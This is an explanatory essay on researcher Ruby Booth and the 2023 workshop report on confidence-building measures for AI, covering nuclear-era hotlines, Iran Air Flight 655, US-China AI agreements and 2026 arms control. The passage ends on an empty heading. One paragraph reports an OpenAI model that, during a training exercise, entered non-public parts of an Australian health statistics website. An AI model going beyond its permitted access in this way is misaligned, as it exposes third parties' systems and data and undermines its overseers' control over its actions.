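# Ruby Booth on confidence-building measures for AI and nuclear security

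## Ruby Booth's work and the ideas behind it

Ruby E. Booth is a cybersecurity researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and other national security problems. She is also a non-resident fellow at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL), a university research group. She studies how people make security decisions, how cyber threats work, and how researchers can use wargames as experiments. She was one of the 23 contributors to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on how AI companies and governments could keep AI from setting off an international crisis.

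A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, often voluntary, that reduces uncertainty between rivals and so lowers the risk of a conflict neither wants. The idea comes from the Cold War. Much of Booth's other research concerns deterrence, which aims to prevent conflict through threats.

### Sandia and Berkeley

Booth holds a doctorate in business administration with a concentration in management information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Ruby E. Booth, Ph.D*, she specialises in how human motivation and decisions about information security interact. So she came to nuclear questions from the study of people and computers, rather than by the more usual route of arms control or weapons physics. She is a principal member of technical staff at Sandia's site in Livermore, California, where she works as a national security systems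 analyst and cybersecurity expert. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile.

Booth has a staff position at Sandia and is a non-resident fellow at BRSL, meaning she is attached to the lab without being based there, according to the author note to *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026). Two 2023 publications each list only one of these affiliations. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) gives Sandia, while the report by Shoker and colleagues, published six months later, gives BRSL, although she had not changed jobs. BRSL is part of the Goldman School of Public Policy at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Leah Walker*, Lawfare's profile of the lab's director. The lab hosted the 2023 workshop with OpenAI's geopolitics team, which probably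 explains why the report lists Booth under BRSL. Andrew Reddie, who founded BRSL and is Booth's most frequent co-author, is also a non-resident fellow at Sandia.

Her writing is not the position of either institution. Shoker and colleagues state that their claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation, and Sandia prints a similar notice on Booth's talks.

### How confidence-building measures work

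States cannot see each other's intentions and often cannot see each other's capabilities. A government that prepares for the worst may do things that look to another government like preparations to attack. This can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens because of actions that were not meant to escalate it. Shoker and colleagues describe confidence-building measures as a way to make state behaviour more predictable. Their historical examples include direct call lines, observers at military exercises and on-site monitoring, all of which have well-documented cases from the Cold War.

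A hotline shortens the time one side has to guess what the other is doing. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which at first carried only teleprinter text. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers who saw American warplanes heading for the war zone would have had to guess whether the United States was joining the war.

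Prior notice deals with a different problem. From outside, a large exercise looks much like the start of an invasion, because in both cases troops leave barracks, fuel moves forward and radio traffic rises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. An announced exercise then causes less alarm, and neighbours can infer more from a large movement that nobody announced. But a state can lie. Warsaw Pact forces held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, weeks before they invaded it.

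On-site observation lets states check such announcements. At Stockholm in 1986, the Helsinki states lowered the threshold for notice and gave one another the right to inspect military activities on the ground, with no right of refusal. In August 1987, American officers used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. An inspector can count vehicles and see whether units carry the ammunition and bridging equipment that an attack would need. A written assurance from the other side can't settle these questions, and a satellite picture may not either.

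CBMs are easier to agree on than treaties. Shoker and colleagues note that they can involve fewer negotiating parties, that governments can change or drop them more easily, and that they can start small and grow into formal rules. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a state may drop a measure in the crisis for which it was meant. States also dislike arrangements that reveal too much about their capabilities. It is also hard to prove that a CBM worked. The June 1967 hotline message reached Moscow and no superpower clash followed, but nobody can know whether one would have happened without the hotline.

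### Threatening and reassuring

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, here by threatening punishment. (Strategists also speak of deterrence by denial, in which the defender makes an attack look likely to fail.) In a set of Sandia slides, Booth's colleagues Reinhardt and Lakkaraju (2019) introduce the subject with the historian Lawrence Freedman's description of deterrence as "a coercive strategy" that uses potential or actual force to influence "a voluntary agent". The agent is voluntary because it can still choose to act, and the threat is meant to make the consequences of acting unacceptable to it.

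A confidence-building measure (CBM) changes what each side believes about the other's plans, but not the consequences of an attack. Whether a CBM or a threat helps depends on what is causing the danger. If a government wants to attack and thinks it can get away with it, a hotline will not stop it, but a credible threat might. If a government is arming because it fears attack, another threat may confirm that fear, while information about what the other side is actually doing could calm it. Officials in a crisis often do not know which kind of government they face, which is one reason the nuclear powers kept both their arsenals and their hotlines.

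Both also depend on communication. Booth and Reddie point out that an adversary cannot take account of a threat it has never heard. They also describe how hard it is to know whether a threat worked, a problem that applies to CBMs too. In their example, the Nation of Purple tells the Republic of Green that it will answer an attack on its infrastructure with a nuclear strike, and Green does not attack. The threat may have worked, or Green may never have planned an attack. Booth and her colleagues built the wargame Tantalus to tell these cases apart.

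Cyberspace makes both approaches harder, and Booth (2021) sets out many of the reasons in *Understanding the Cyber Conflict Landscape*, a slide deck she wrote alone. She rejects two popular beliefs: that cyber deterrence is impossible, and that it is already working. She thinks it probably works differently above and below the threshold of armed conflict, and that any discussion must specify what one is trying to deter. She then lists eleven difficulties. For example, victims often detect an intrusion late and struggle to attribute it. Offensive and defensive operations are hard to tell apart, and the effects of cyber weapons are uncertain. Deterrence across domains, such as a military threat against a cyber attack, may itself escalate the conflict. The slides were made for a talk, so Booth asserts more in them than she demonstrates.

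Several items on that list are failures of information, which CBMs exist to reduce, and Booth includes among them a lack of international norms for behaviour in cyberspace. But she also lists a sharper dilemma over whether to reveal or conceal a capability, because the other side can defend against it relatively easily once it knows about it. An army can let foreign officers watch its tanks without making them useless, but a cyber unit that showed a rival its tools would probably lose the use of them, since the rival would fix the weaknesses they exploit. Stockholm-style transparency would therefore need a good deal of adjustment to work for software.

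Five years later, Booth returned to the need for clarity about what is to be deterred. She and Reddie explain that "cyber deterrence" can mean either deterring any attack by a cyber threat or deterring a cyber attack by any threat. Analysts who don't say which they mean can argue at length even when they agree.

### The 2021 talks on ethical AI

Hotlines and inspections help governments learn about each other, but a government can also misjudge the information its own systems produce. *More is not better when Designing Ethical ML/AI* (Booth, 2021) addresses this second problem. It is the abstract of an August 2021 talk on machine learning (ML) and AI, and is Booth's one substantial solo text on AI.

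Booth starts with methods that look for patterns in large collections of data with little human involvement, such as unsupervised clustering and association rule learning. Unsupervised clustering groups records by similarity, without anyone labelling them first. Association rule learning looks for things that tend to occur together, such as goods that shoppers buy on the same trip. Both will produce a result from almost any collection of data, whether or not anyone has vetted it. Booth warns that decision makers may then act on the result "without a clear sense of the limits of the recommendations". Those limits are hard to find if nobody fully knows what went into the data.

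Her second warning is about history. Large data sets often contain poor decisions of the past, and a system that bases future decisions on them can amplify old biases, inefficiencies and injustice. Ordinary statistics supports the title's claim that more is not better. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does nothing about an error that runs through the whole collection. If a lender spent decades refusing loans to people from certain districts, ten million of its records will teach a model the same habit as ten thousand, only with more apparent precision. (The lender is an illustration and does not come from Booth, who promises her own examples of innocuous-looking data elements that lead to discriminatory algorithms.)

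Booth's remedy is to move test cases earlier in the design process. Early tests can reveal faults while the team can still change which data it uses, before it has built the system and promised it to someone. This seems right, but a test case catches only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and Booth herself says that people often do not know what their data contain. She also wants work on AI placed in a wider ethical framework, so that designers can foresee harm and prepare remedies before the damage is beyond repair.

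Booth ends the abstract by saying that it does not matter how "true" results are if people do not trust them. This is slightly at odds with the opening worry about people trusting results too much. The two are consistent if the aim is for users to trust a system as much as its record justifies and no more, but Booth does not say this explicitly.

The talk's abstract contains no data or worked case, and it does not discuss nuclear weapons or any other military use. The argument might extend to nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and that order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Real nuclear crises are few, so an AI system for that setting would have to learn from thin or artificial data whose limits are hard to establish. Booth does not make that extension in the abstract. A second version of the talk, Sandia National Laboratories' *More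 is not better when Designing Ethical AI/ML* (2021), followed in September with the last two abbreviations in the title reversed. Its public record has no abstract and adds little beyond the date.

### Solo and joint work

Booth's solo work consists mostly of talks. Besides the two on ethical AI and the slides on cyber conflict, Sandia National Laboratories credits her alone with a 2021 presentation on ethical pitfalls in wargaming. Booth (2023), *Optimizing Contextual Realism*, discusses how closely a wargame should resemble the world. She argues, much as she did about data, that perfect realism is impossible and also undesirable, because it distracts players from the central question and brings in influences that the researcher cannot separate. She advises designers to list everything they might include, divide the list into essentials and "nice to haves", remove the second group, and repeat.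 Designers can also cut too much, because players' choices have to reflect real decisions and findings apply only to settings that share the realities in the game. The 2023 slides mention nuclear weapons once, in connection with SIGNAL, a wargame about nuclear escalation, and do not mention AI.

Booth wrote her longer texts with others. She and Joshua Letchford, a Sandia colleague, wrote a 2021 presentation on games for collective conflict resolution and draft rules for a game called ASSENT. The game builds NATO's procedure for reaching consensus into the play, so that new staff can practise alliance decisions in a crisis (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023, *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*). Booth also shared the credit for a talk, *An overview of Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Lakkaraju, Booth and Reddie, 2022). The chapter by Reddie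 and four colleagues appeared under a new title, "Cyber Wargames as Synthetic Data", in a book edited by Smith, Kollars and Schechter (2023).

Booth's own contribution is hardest to identify in the 2023 report on AI. Shoker and colleagues list the first two authors by contribution and the other 21 alphabetically, so Booth's fourth place reflects her surname. They say that every author made a substantive contribution, but this could mean sharing ideas at the workshop, writing, or giving editorial advice. Booth therefore helped to produce the report's proposals, but no particular passage is identifiably hers.

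Booth appears to have published nothing on her own about AI and nuclear stability together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ethical mindsets for Military AI and ML teams* (2024) sounds like a follow-up to her 2021 talks, but its public record lists no individual author, so there is no basis for attributing it to her. BRSL is a partner in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a project to draft specific policies for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations, but the project description mentions the lab and not Booth. Her July 2026 article with Reddie is about deterrence and discusses AI only briefly. Booth and Reddie remark that AI tools are making it easier to enter the cyber domain, which in their view makes any sign that casual attackers can be deterred more useful in practice.

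## The 2023 workshop report on confidence-building measures for AI

The report that Booth helped write collects expert opinion and contains no experiment. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and BRSL brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who heard presentations and then designed possible measures in breakout groups. OpenAI posted the proceedings in August 2023. According to a summary that Shoker and colleagues published that September, the participants drew on personal experience, history and CBMs from other fields. Some chose to remain anonymous, so readers cannot tell exactly who took part. The proceedings are useful as a list of options and of the objections that insiders saw at the time, but they are not evidence that any option works.

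The report covers foundation models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data that can be adapted to many tasks. Such a model might garble an intelligence summary, imitate a president or help someone build a weapon. Shoker and colleagues concede that many of these dangers were still "nascent or empirically unconfirmed", so they argue partly from accidents with older technology.

The workshop report also leaves out cyber risks, Booth's specialism, on the grounds that cyber conflict already has its own legal manuals, NATO statements and UN talks, and deserves a separate forum. Yet several of the measures it proposes for AI are modelled on cybersecurity practices, including emergency response teams and multinational exercises.

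### Why not a treaty?

A treaty has to define what it covers, which is difficult with AI. Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deal with things that states recognise as weapons. A language model that summarises drone footage is not obviously a weapon, though it could influence a decision to shoot. Developers also tend to discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a detailed treaty might be out of date before it took effect. Confidence-building measures can change with the technology, and a government that would not stake its credibility on a treaty may still be willing to try one.

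For AI in particular, Shoker and colleagues also separate research on a model's capabilities from research on its safety. Knowing nuclear physics is a capability, for example, while refusing to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. A company can share its work on refusals without telling competitors how to build a stronger model, and companies already publish some safety research on this basis. States that don't want to reveal their strength might agree to share safety research for the same reason.

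The division is probably not this clear. A test for dangerous chemical knowledge shows a rival what the tester is worried about, and the score reveals something about the model's ability.

### Hotlines and incident reports

If a rival's drone opens fire, a government may not know whether a commander ordered the attack or the software failed. A hotline would let it ask who or what was responsible, and would let both sides state in advance which actions they would not tolerate. Governments would run these hotlines, building on the ones they already have for military crises. Shoker and colleagues admit that a hotline is only useful if both sides are willing to use it. They also note that in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis messages between the other two.

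Incident sharing means telling other organisations about failures they have not seen themselves. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship off Singapore, and 10 sailors died. New touchscreen controls, and the crew's confusion about their settings, contributed to the accident. Anyone installing similar controls would want to know this. AI companies could meet to discuss incidents, or report them to a shared body modelled on the computer emergency response teams that handle cyber attacks. Public databases of AI incidents existed in 2023 but consisted mostly of journalists' investigations.

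The participants did not settle what would count as an incident. Discovering that a model can design a toxin is very different from discovering a spam campaign that uses an ordinary model. They also left open why a company would volunteer bad news, and how anyone could check its reports without exposing trade secrets or users' data. Other industries manage with anonymised reports and trusted third parties, so the problem looks solvable among companies. It is harder between rival armed forces, because reporting a failure also reveals a weakness.

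### System cards and watermarks

A system card reduces uncertainty about an AI system by giving the developer's account of its intended uses, limits and test results. Shoker and colleagues want military cards to cover the risk that operators rely on a system too much, to help outsiders interpret accidents. They cite a 2021 report to the UN Security Council that described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon used in combat. Experts disagreed about the description, partly because they could not tell how autonomously the drone had operated, and a system card would at least have given them a starting point.

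But outsiders have trouble checking a card. Many cards describe the base model, while the public can use only a version that the developer has trained further for safety. An adversary may also have reasons to exaggerate its model's abilities or play them down. The authors therefore want other activities, such as joint testing, to back up the cards. They also complain that many cards are posted on websites for programmers, in language that policymakers struggle to follow.

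Provenance methods help people judge whether a message or image is real. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender. One method attaches a cryptographic record to a file that shows which model made it and how it was later edited. A group of companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC develops technical standards for such records. Watermarking instead puts a pattern into the content. In text, this can be a run of improbable word choices that readers would miss but software could detect. Developers would have to build these tools in, but a government could promise, even unilaterally, to use them in its own diplomacy.

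Paraphrasing a text or compressing an image can remove its watermark. A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine recording so that it looks artificial. In a crisis, this might be more dangerous than removing a watermark, because a government could dismiss a real warning as a fake. Some states may not want the problem solved, because they value operations that nobody can trace back to them.

### Joint exercises and shared tests

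Red teaming means probing a system for dangerous abilities or failures. When several organisations do it together, each can see how a model behaves without relying on the developer's account. Shoker and colleagues point out that people with little background in machine learning can do this, so diplomats and officers could take part. They cite as a precedent Locked Shields, an annual cyber defence exercise hosted by a NATO-affiliated centre, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022.

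In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis. Rivals can use it to learn how the other side's emergency procedures work and which events would alarm it. Governments could take part directly or send former officials and academics, and the UN's disarmament research institute could host the exercise. The report acknowledges that even simulations are hard to organise where trust is low. Allies, who need these exercises least, can therefore hold them most easily.

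The last item on the list, dataset and evaluation sharing, is mainly for AI companies. They would exchange collections of dangerous requests and tests of whether a model refuses them. This reduces uncertainty about whether another company's model would help a terrorist make a chemical or biological weapon. It would help small developers most, as they cannot afford a large team of outside experts. However, American export rules restrict what technical information about weapons may reach foreigners, so many companies test only with uncontrolled information, which may leave the most sensitive questions untested. Refusals also cover only known dangers, so they would miss a new compound discovered by a future model. The report suggests starting with material that is public but hard to find, since sharing it carries less risk.

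Shoker and colleagues acknowledged in their summary that each of these proposals still needed a timetable, a division of work between companies and governments, and named people with the authority to run it.

### Verification and approval procedures

Most of these measures depend on somebody's honesty. Verification, in which one party checks another's conduct for itself, would reduce that dependence, but the precedents for it are weaker than the workshop report implies. Shoker and colleagues wrongly include the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, among agreements that provide for checks by third parties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the biological convention has no formal verification system, and states have notoriously violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a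 member to demand an inspection at short notice, but no member has ever used that right.

AI verification has mostly meant monitoring hardware, because software is easy to copy and hide. Shoker and colleagues doubt this is enough. Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, and anyone can adapt an open model or pay to use a commercial one online. Restricting chips also doesn't affect how a state uses the systems it already has.

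The report also suggests an easier measure that is not in its main list. A government could publish how it tests and approves military AI, including the minimum standard a system must meet. It could disclose less by naming only the officials who must approve a system, or less still by defining only which capabilities need extra approval. The report cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, as partial progress. One government can do this alone, without revealing a system's design. A published procedure does not prove that anyone follows it, but it gives rivals and legislators something specific to ask about.

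### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Shoker and colleagues use the disaster as their main example of people trusting a machine too much. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system, then the most advanced air defence system in the world, mistook the Airbus for a military aircraft. The system later corrected the error, but the crew still relied on the first identification. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged correctly that the plane was civilian but said nothing, because he trusted Aegis over his own judgment.

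The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), however, found that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that its data were accurate. An aircraft's transponder answers a ship's radio query with a code. Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout, and Aegis recorded no other. A member of the ship's crew had left his separate query equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airport from which the plane had taken off. He probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground there, and he announced an F-14 fighter. Aegis also showed the plane climbing steadily, but several of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

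The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit what they expected. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

The US military was investigating itself and had an interest in defending an expensive system, but this finding comes from the ship's data tapes, which are better evidence than the crew's memories. The design was also partly at fault. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and the inquiry recommended reconsidering that. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, adds that the computers had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American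 jet far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the American jet. The inquiry never fully explained the reports of a descent, but suggested that a crew member might have confused altitude with range.

Some people still trusted the machine too much, but most of them were not looking at its data. The captain of the *Sides* assumed that the cruiser had better information than he did. The admiral who agreed to the attack could not check the identification, and the inquiry lists his confidence in Aegis among his reasons. People gave the mistaken identification more weight because of the system's reputation, even though the system's own data contradicted it. In her 2021 talk on ethical AI, Booth raised a similar worry about people who act on a system's output without knowing its limits, though nothing shows that she supplied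 this example.

Of the proposed measures, a hotline between Washington and Tehran would have been far too slow to help. A direct radio link between the ships and civilian air traffic control might have worked, since controllers were talking to the pilot during much of the flight. UPI (1988) reported from the UN aviation agency's inquiry that the Americans sent seven warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. They sent four more on the civilian distress frequency, which the crew may not have been monitoring, and none on the frequencies that air traffic control used. The US investigators noted that American ships had few suitable radios and lacked current information on commercial flights. Flight 655 was also 27 minutes late, so a printed timetable was of little use. Live flight data from the airport would have been better, and would have served the same purpose as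 prior notice of military exercises.

A system card might have reminded the captain of the *Sides* what Aegis could not do. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote after the disaster that nobody had advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. But an officer in battle will not stop to read a document, so training matters more. The inquiry recommended missile drills in which some of the target drones fly like airliners, which is close to what the workshop's participants wanted from joint exercises. Transponder codes also show the limits of provenance marks. Every aircraft can send the civilian code, so the captain could not treat it as proof that the plane was harmless.

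### The call that China declined

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Mo (2023), in *China rejects US call for phone talks*, quotes the Chinese defence ministry as explaining that the shooting "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue.

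This case is awkward for a measure that is supposed to work in a crisis, and Shoker and colleagues discuss it openly. They answer that hotlines may work only if the parties share a view of the risks and believe that CBMs reduce them. Joint red teaming, table-top exercises and incident reports could help create that shared view. Their answer is reasonable but somewhat circular, because a state that will not answer a hotline may not want to join an exercise either.

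China had already cut off military talks the previous August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to Ruwitch (2023), in *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*. Beijing was withholding contact in protest. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, offers a related explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. He thinks that China's military does not want Americans to feel safe patrolling near its coast, and prefers them to be "anxious and nervous". He also recalls that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach the Chinese leader after two military aircraft collided in 2001. If Green is right, the two sides may understand the risk equally well and still disagree about whether to reduce it, and more information would not settle that disagreement.

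Victor Cha, another former official, gave the same newspaper a less calculating reason, which is that Chinese officers fear blame and nobody wants to carry bad news to the top. Exercises might help by establishing in advance who is allowed to pick up the telephone. Moscow behaved differently in the same month. The White House told the Kremlin about President Joe Biden's visit to Kyiv hours before he left, although the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. The two governments had decades of practice with such messages. Green traces the habit to the Cuban missile crisis and worries that Washington and Beijing may need a similar scare before they develop it.

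### What carries over from nuclear arms control

As with nuclear weapons, rivals in AI have to judge each other's intentions from incomplete information. But governments owned the nuclear weapons and could make promises about them, whereas private companies build most foundation models. A company can publish a system card without a treaty, but it cannot promise how an army will behave. Shoker and colleagues point out that a government may struggle to reassure a rival about AI if it does not know what companies on its own territory have built.

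Inspection is the other main difference. Two of the workshop's breakout groups independently proposed something like an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, a comparison the report calls "potentially problematic". The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of fissile material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent. An inspector can recognise enriched uranium without being able to build a bomb, but may need abilities close to an advanced model's own to judge what that model can do.

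Researchers are trying to translate a neural network's internal workings into concepts that people can understand, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

Supporters of the comparison have answers to some of the objections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three main criticisms: that states do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. It replies that international summits and scientific reports are helping to build agreement on the danger, and it cites assessments that credit the IAEA with considerable success, including in monitoring for violations. The objection about software is harder to answer, and the best hope is hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*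 (2026) quotes the researcher Baker's view that, with preparation, verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control, though it stresses the limits of the analogy.

Because chips are physical objects, inspectors could count them much as they count centrifuges, which could support a limit on training very large models. Counting chips would not reveal whether a rival's command post relies on AI, or how far its officers trust it. For questions like these, where formal verification is not feasible, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars draw instead on the norms, transparency, expert communities and CBMs of nuclear history. The workshop had reached roughly the same conclusion in 2023.

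Workshop participants also suggested an incentive modelled on the IAEA, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes as well as inspecting them. States that accept monitoring of their AI could gain access to shared testing facilities, and later to data and subsidies for young companies. Shoker and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to persuade the United States and China, which already have plenty of data. Weaker states might also refuse if they believed the measures would leave them further behind.

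## What governments and AI companies have done since 2023

Governments and AI companies have adopted versions of several measures in the workshop report. Booth had no known part in these events, and the opinions below are other people's. The adoption of these measures does not show that the report had any influence, because hotlines, incident reports and safety tests were all familiar before 2023, and officials could have borrowed them from aviation or the Cold War.

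### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither president signed anything, so the statement is political and has no legal force. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, describes the statement as an agreement never to give AI the authority to launch. This is a natural reading, although the presidents did not define "human control".

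They also dealt only with the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the alarm to Soviet leaders, they would still have decided whether to launch, but in the belief that missiles were coming. The Lima wording would allow software to do that job.

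Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, makes a similar point about current systems in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). She writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision-making, so it can affect how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions. She doubts that human control means much if AI has left leaders so little time that they have to rely on it.

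In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would plausibly cover early warning and the advice that reaches a president. About 60 states endorsed the same wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Two months later, Xi accepted narrower wording in Lima.

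In 2024, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also published Ioana Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*. Including many states makes sense because a drone or a forged video from a small country can also start a crisis. The drawback, as Seoul showed, is that a large group can agree on strong language without the country whose agreement matters most.

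Nobody outside the two governments can verify the Lima understanding. An inspector would need to examine the software in command posts and warning centres, which are among each country's most secret places. Even full access might not settle the matter, because an officer who approves every recommendation a machine makes is still formally in control. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who runs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, complains that "human in the loop" has no agreed definition and that no mechanism holds governments to it. He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment and to have their military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. He also proposes independent audits and automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear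 escalation. Secrecy would hinder audits as it would inspections. Regular reports seem a more realistic start, since each government could decide how much to disclose.

The US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers notes. China can't check whether the Pentagon complies, but the act offers some reassurance because its text is public and it does not lapse when a president leaves office.

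In November 2026 the two countries appeared to go further. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Bessent's summary in a television interview is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima statement, which both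 governments published.

### Nuclear agreements in 2026

These statements about AI came as older nuclear agreements were failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for up to 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges, and notices of missile movements. Much of this sharing of information had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia said then that it would still give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, so a modest CBM remained in place despite the dispute that disabled a much more ambitious treaty.

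In May 2026 the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreeing on a final document, for the third time in a row. The treaty remains in force. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The centre doubts that Cold War superpower treaties can serve as a model for three nuclear peers with unresolved political disputes.

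Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains nothing about AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on reducing arsenals. China has always refused such three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller, with about 600 warheads against 3,700 for the United States, according to AI Frontiers. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

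Officials could still use the promised dialogue to discuss how each country puts AI into early-warning systems, a topic no leader has yet promised to discuss.

### The channel for AI incidents

Governments have made more progress on crisis communication. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without producing a joint statement. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in one term. The Chinese text refers to AI, and the American text to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. Either government could later exploit this difference by arguing that an ordinary targeting program is not a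 superintelligent one.

Bessent expects each government to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public documents do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 2023 workshop also left the definition of an incident open.

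A recent case shows why the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a website with Australian health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. A quick message from Washington could have helped, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told the US government, and if Chinese officials had believed the explanation. They might have doubted it, because a real spy agency would also have every reason to blame a runaway model.

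The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement light on details. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make relations more durable. Such contact matters because China refused an urgent call in 2023, and officials who deal with each other every month may find it easier to pick up the phone. Neither the channel nor the memorandum has yet been tested in a public crisis.

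### Incident reports and the Manchester Compact

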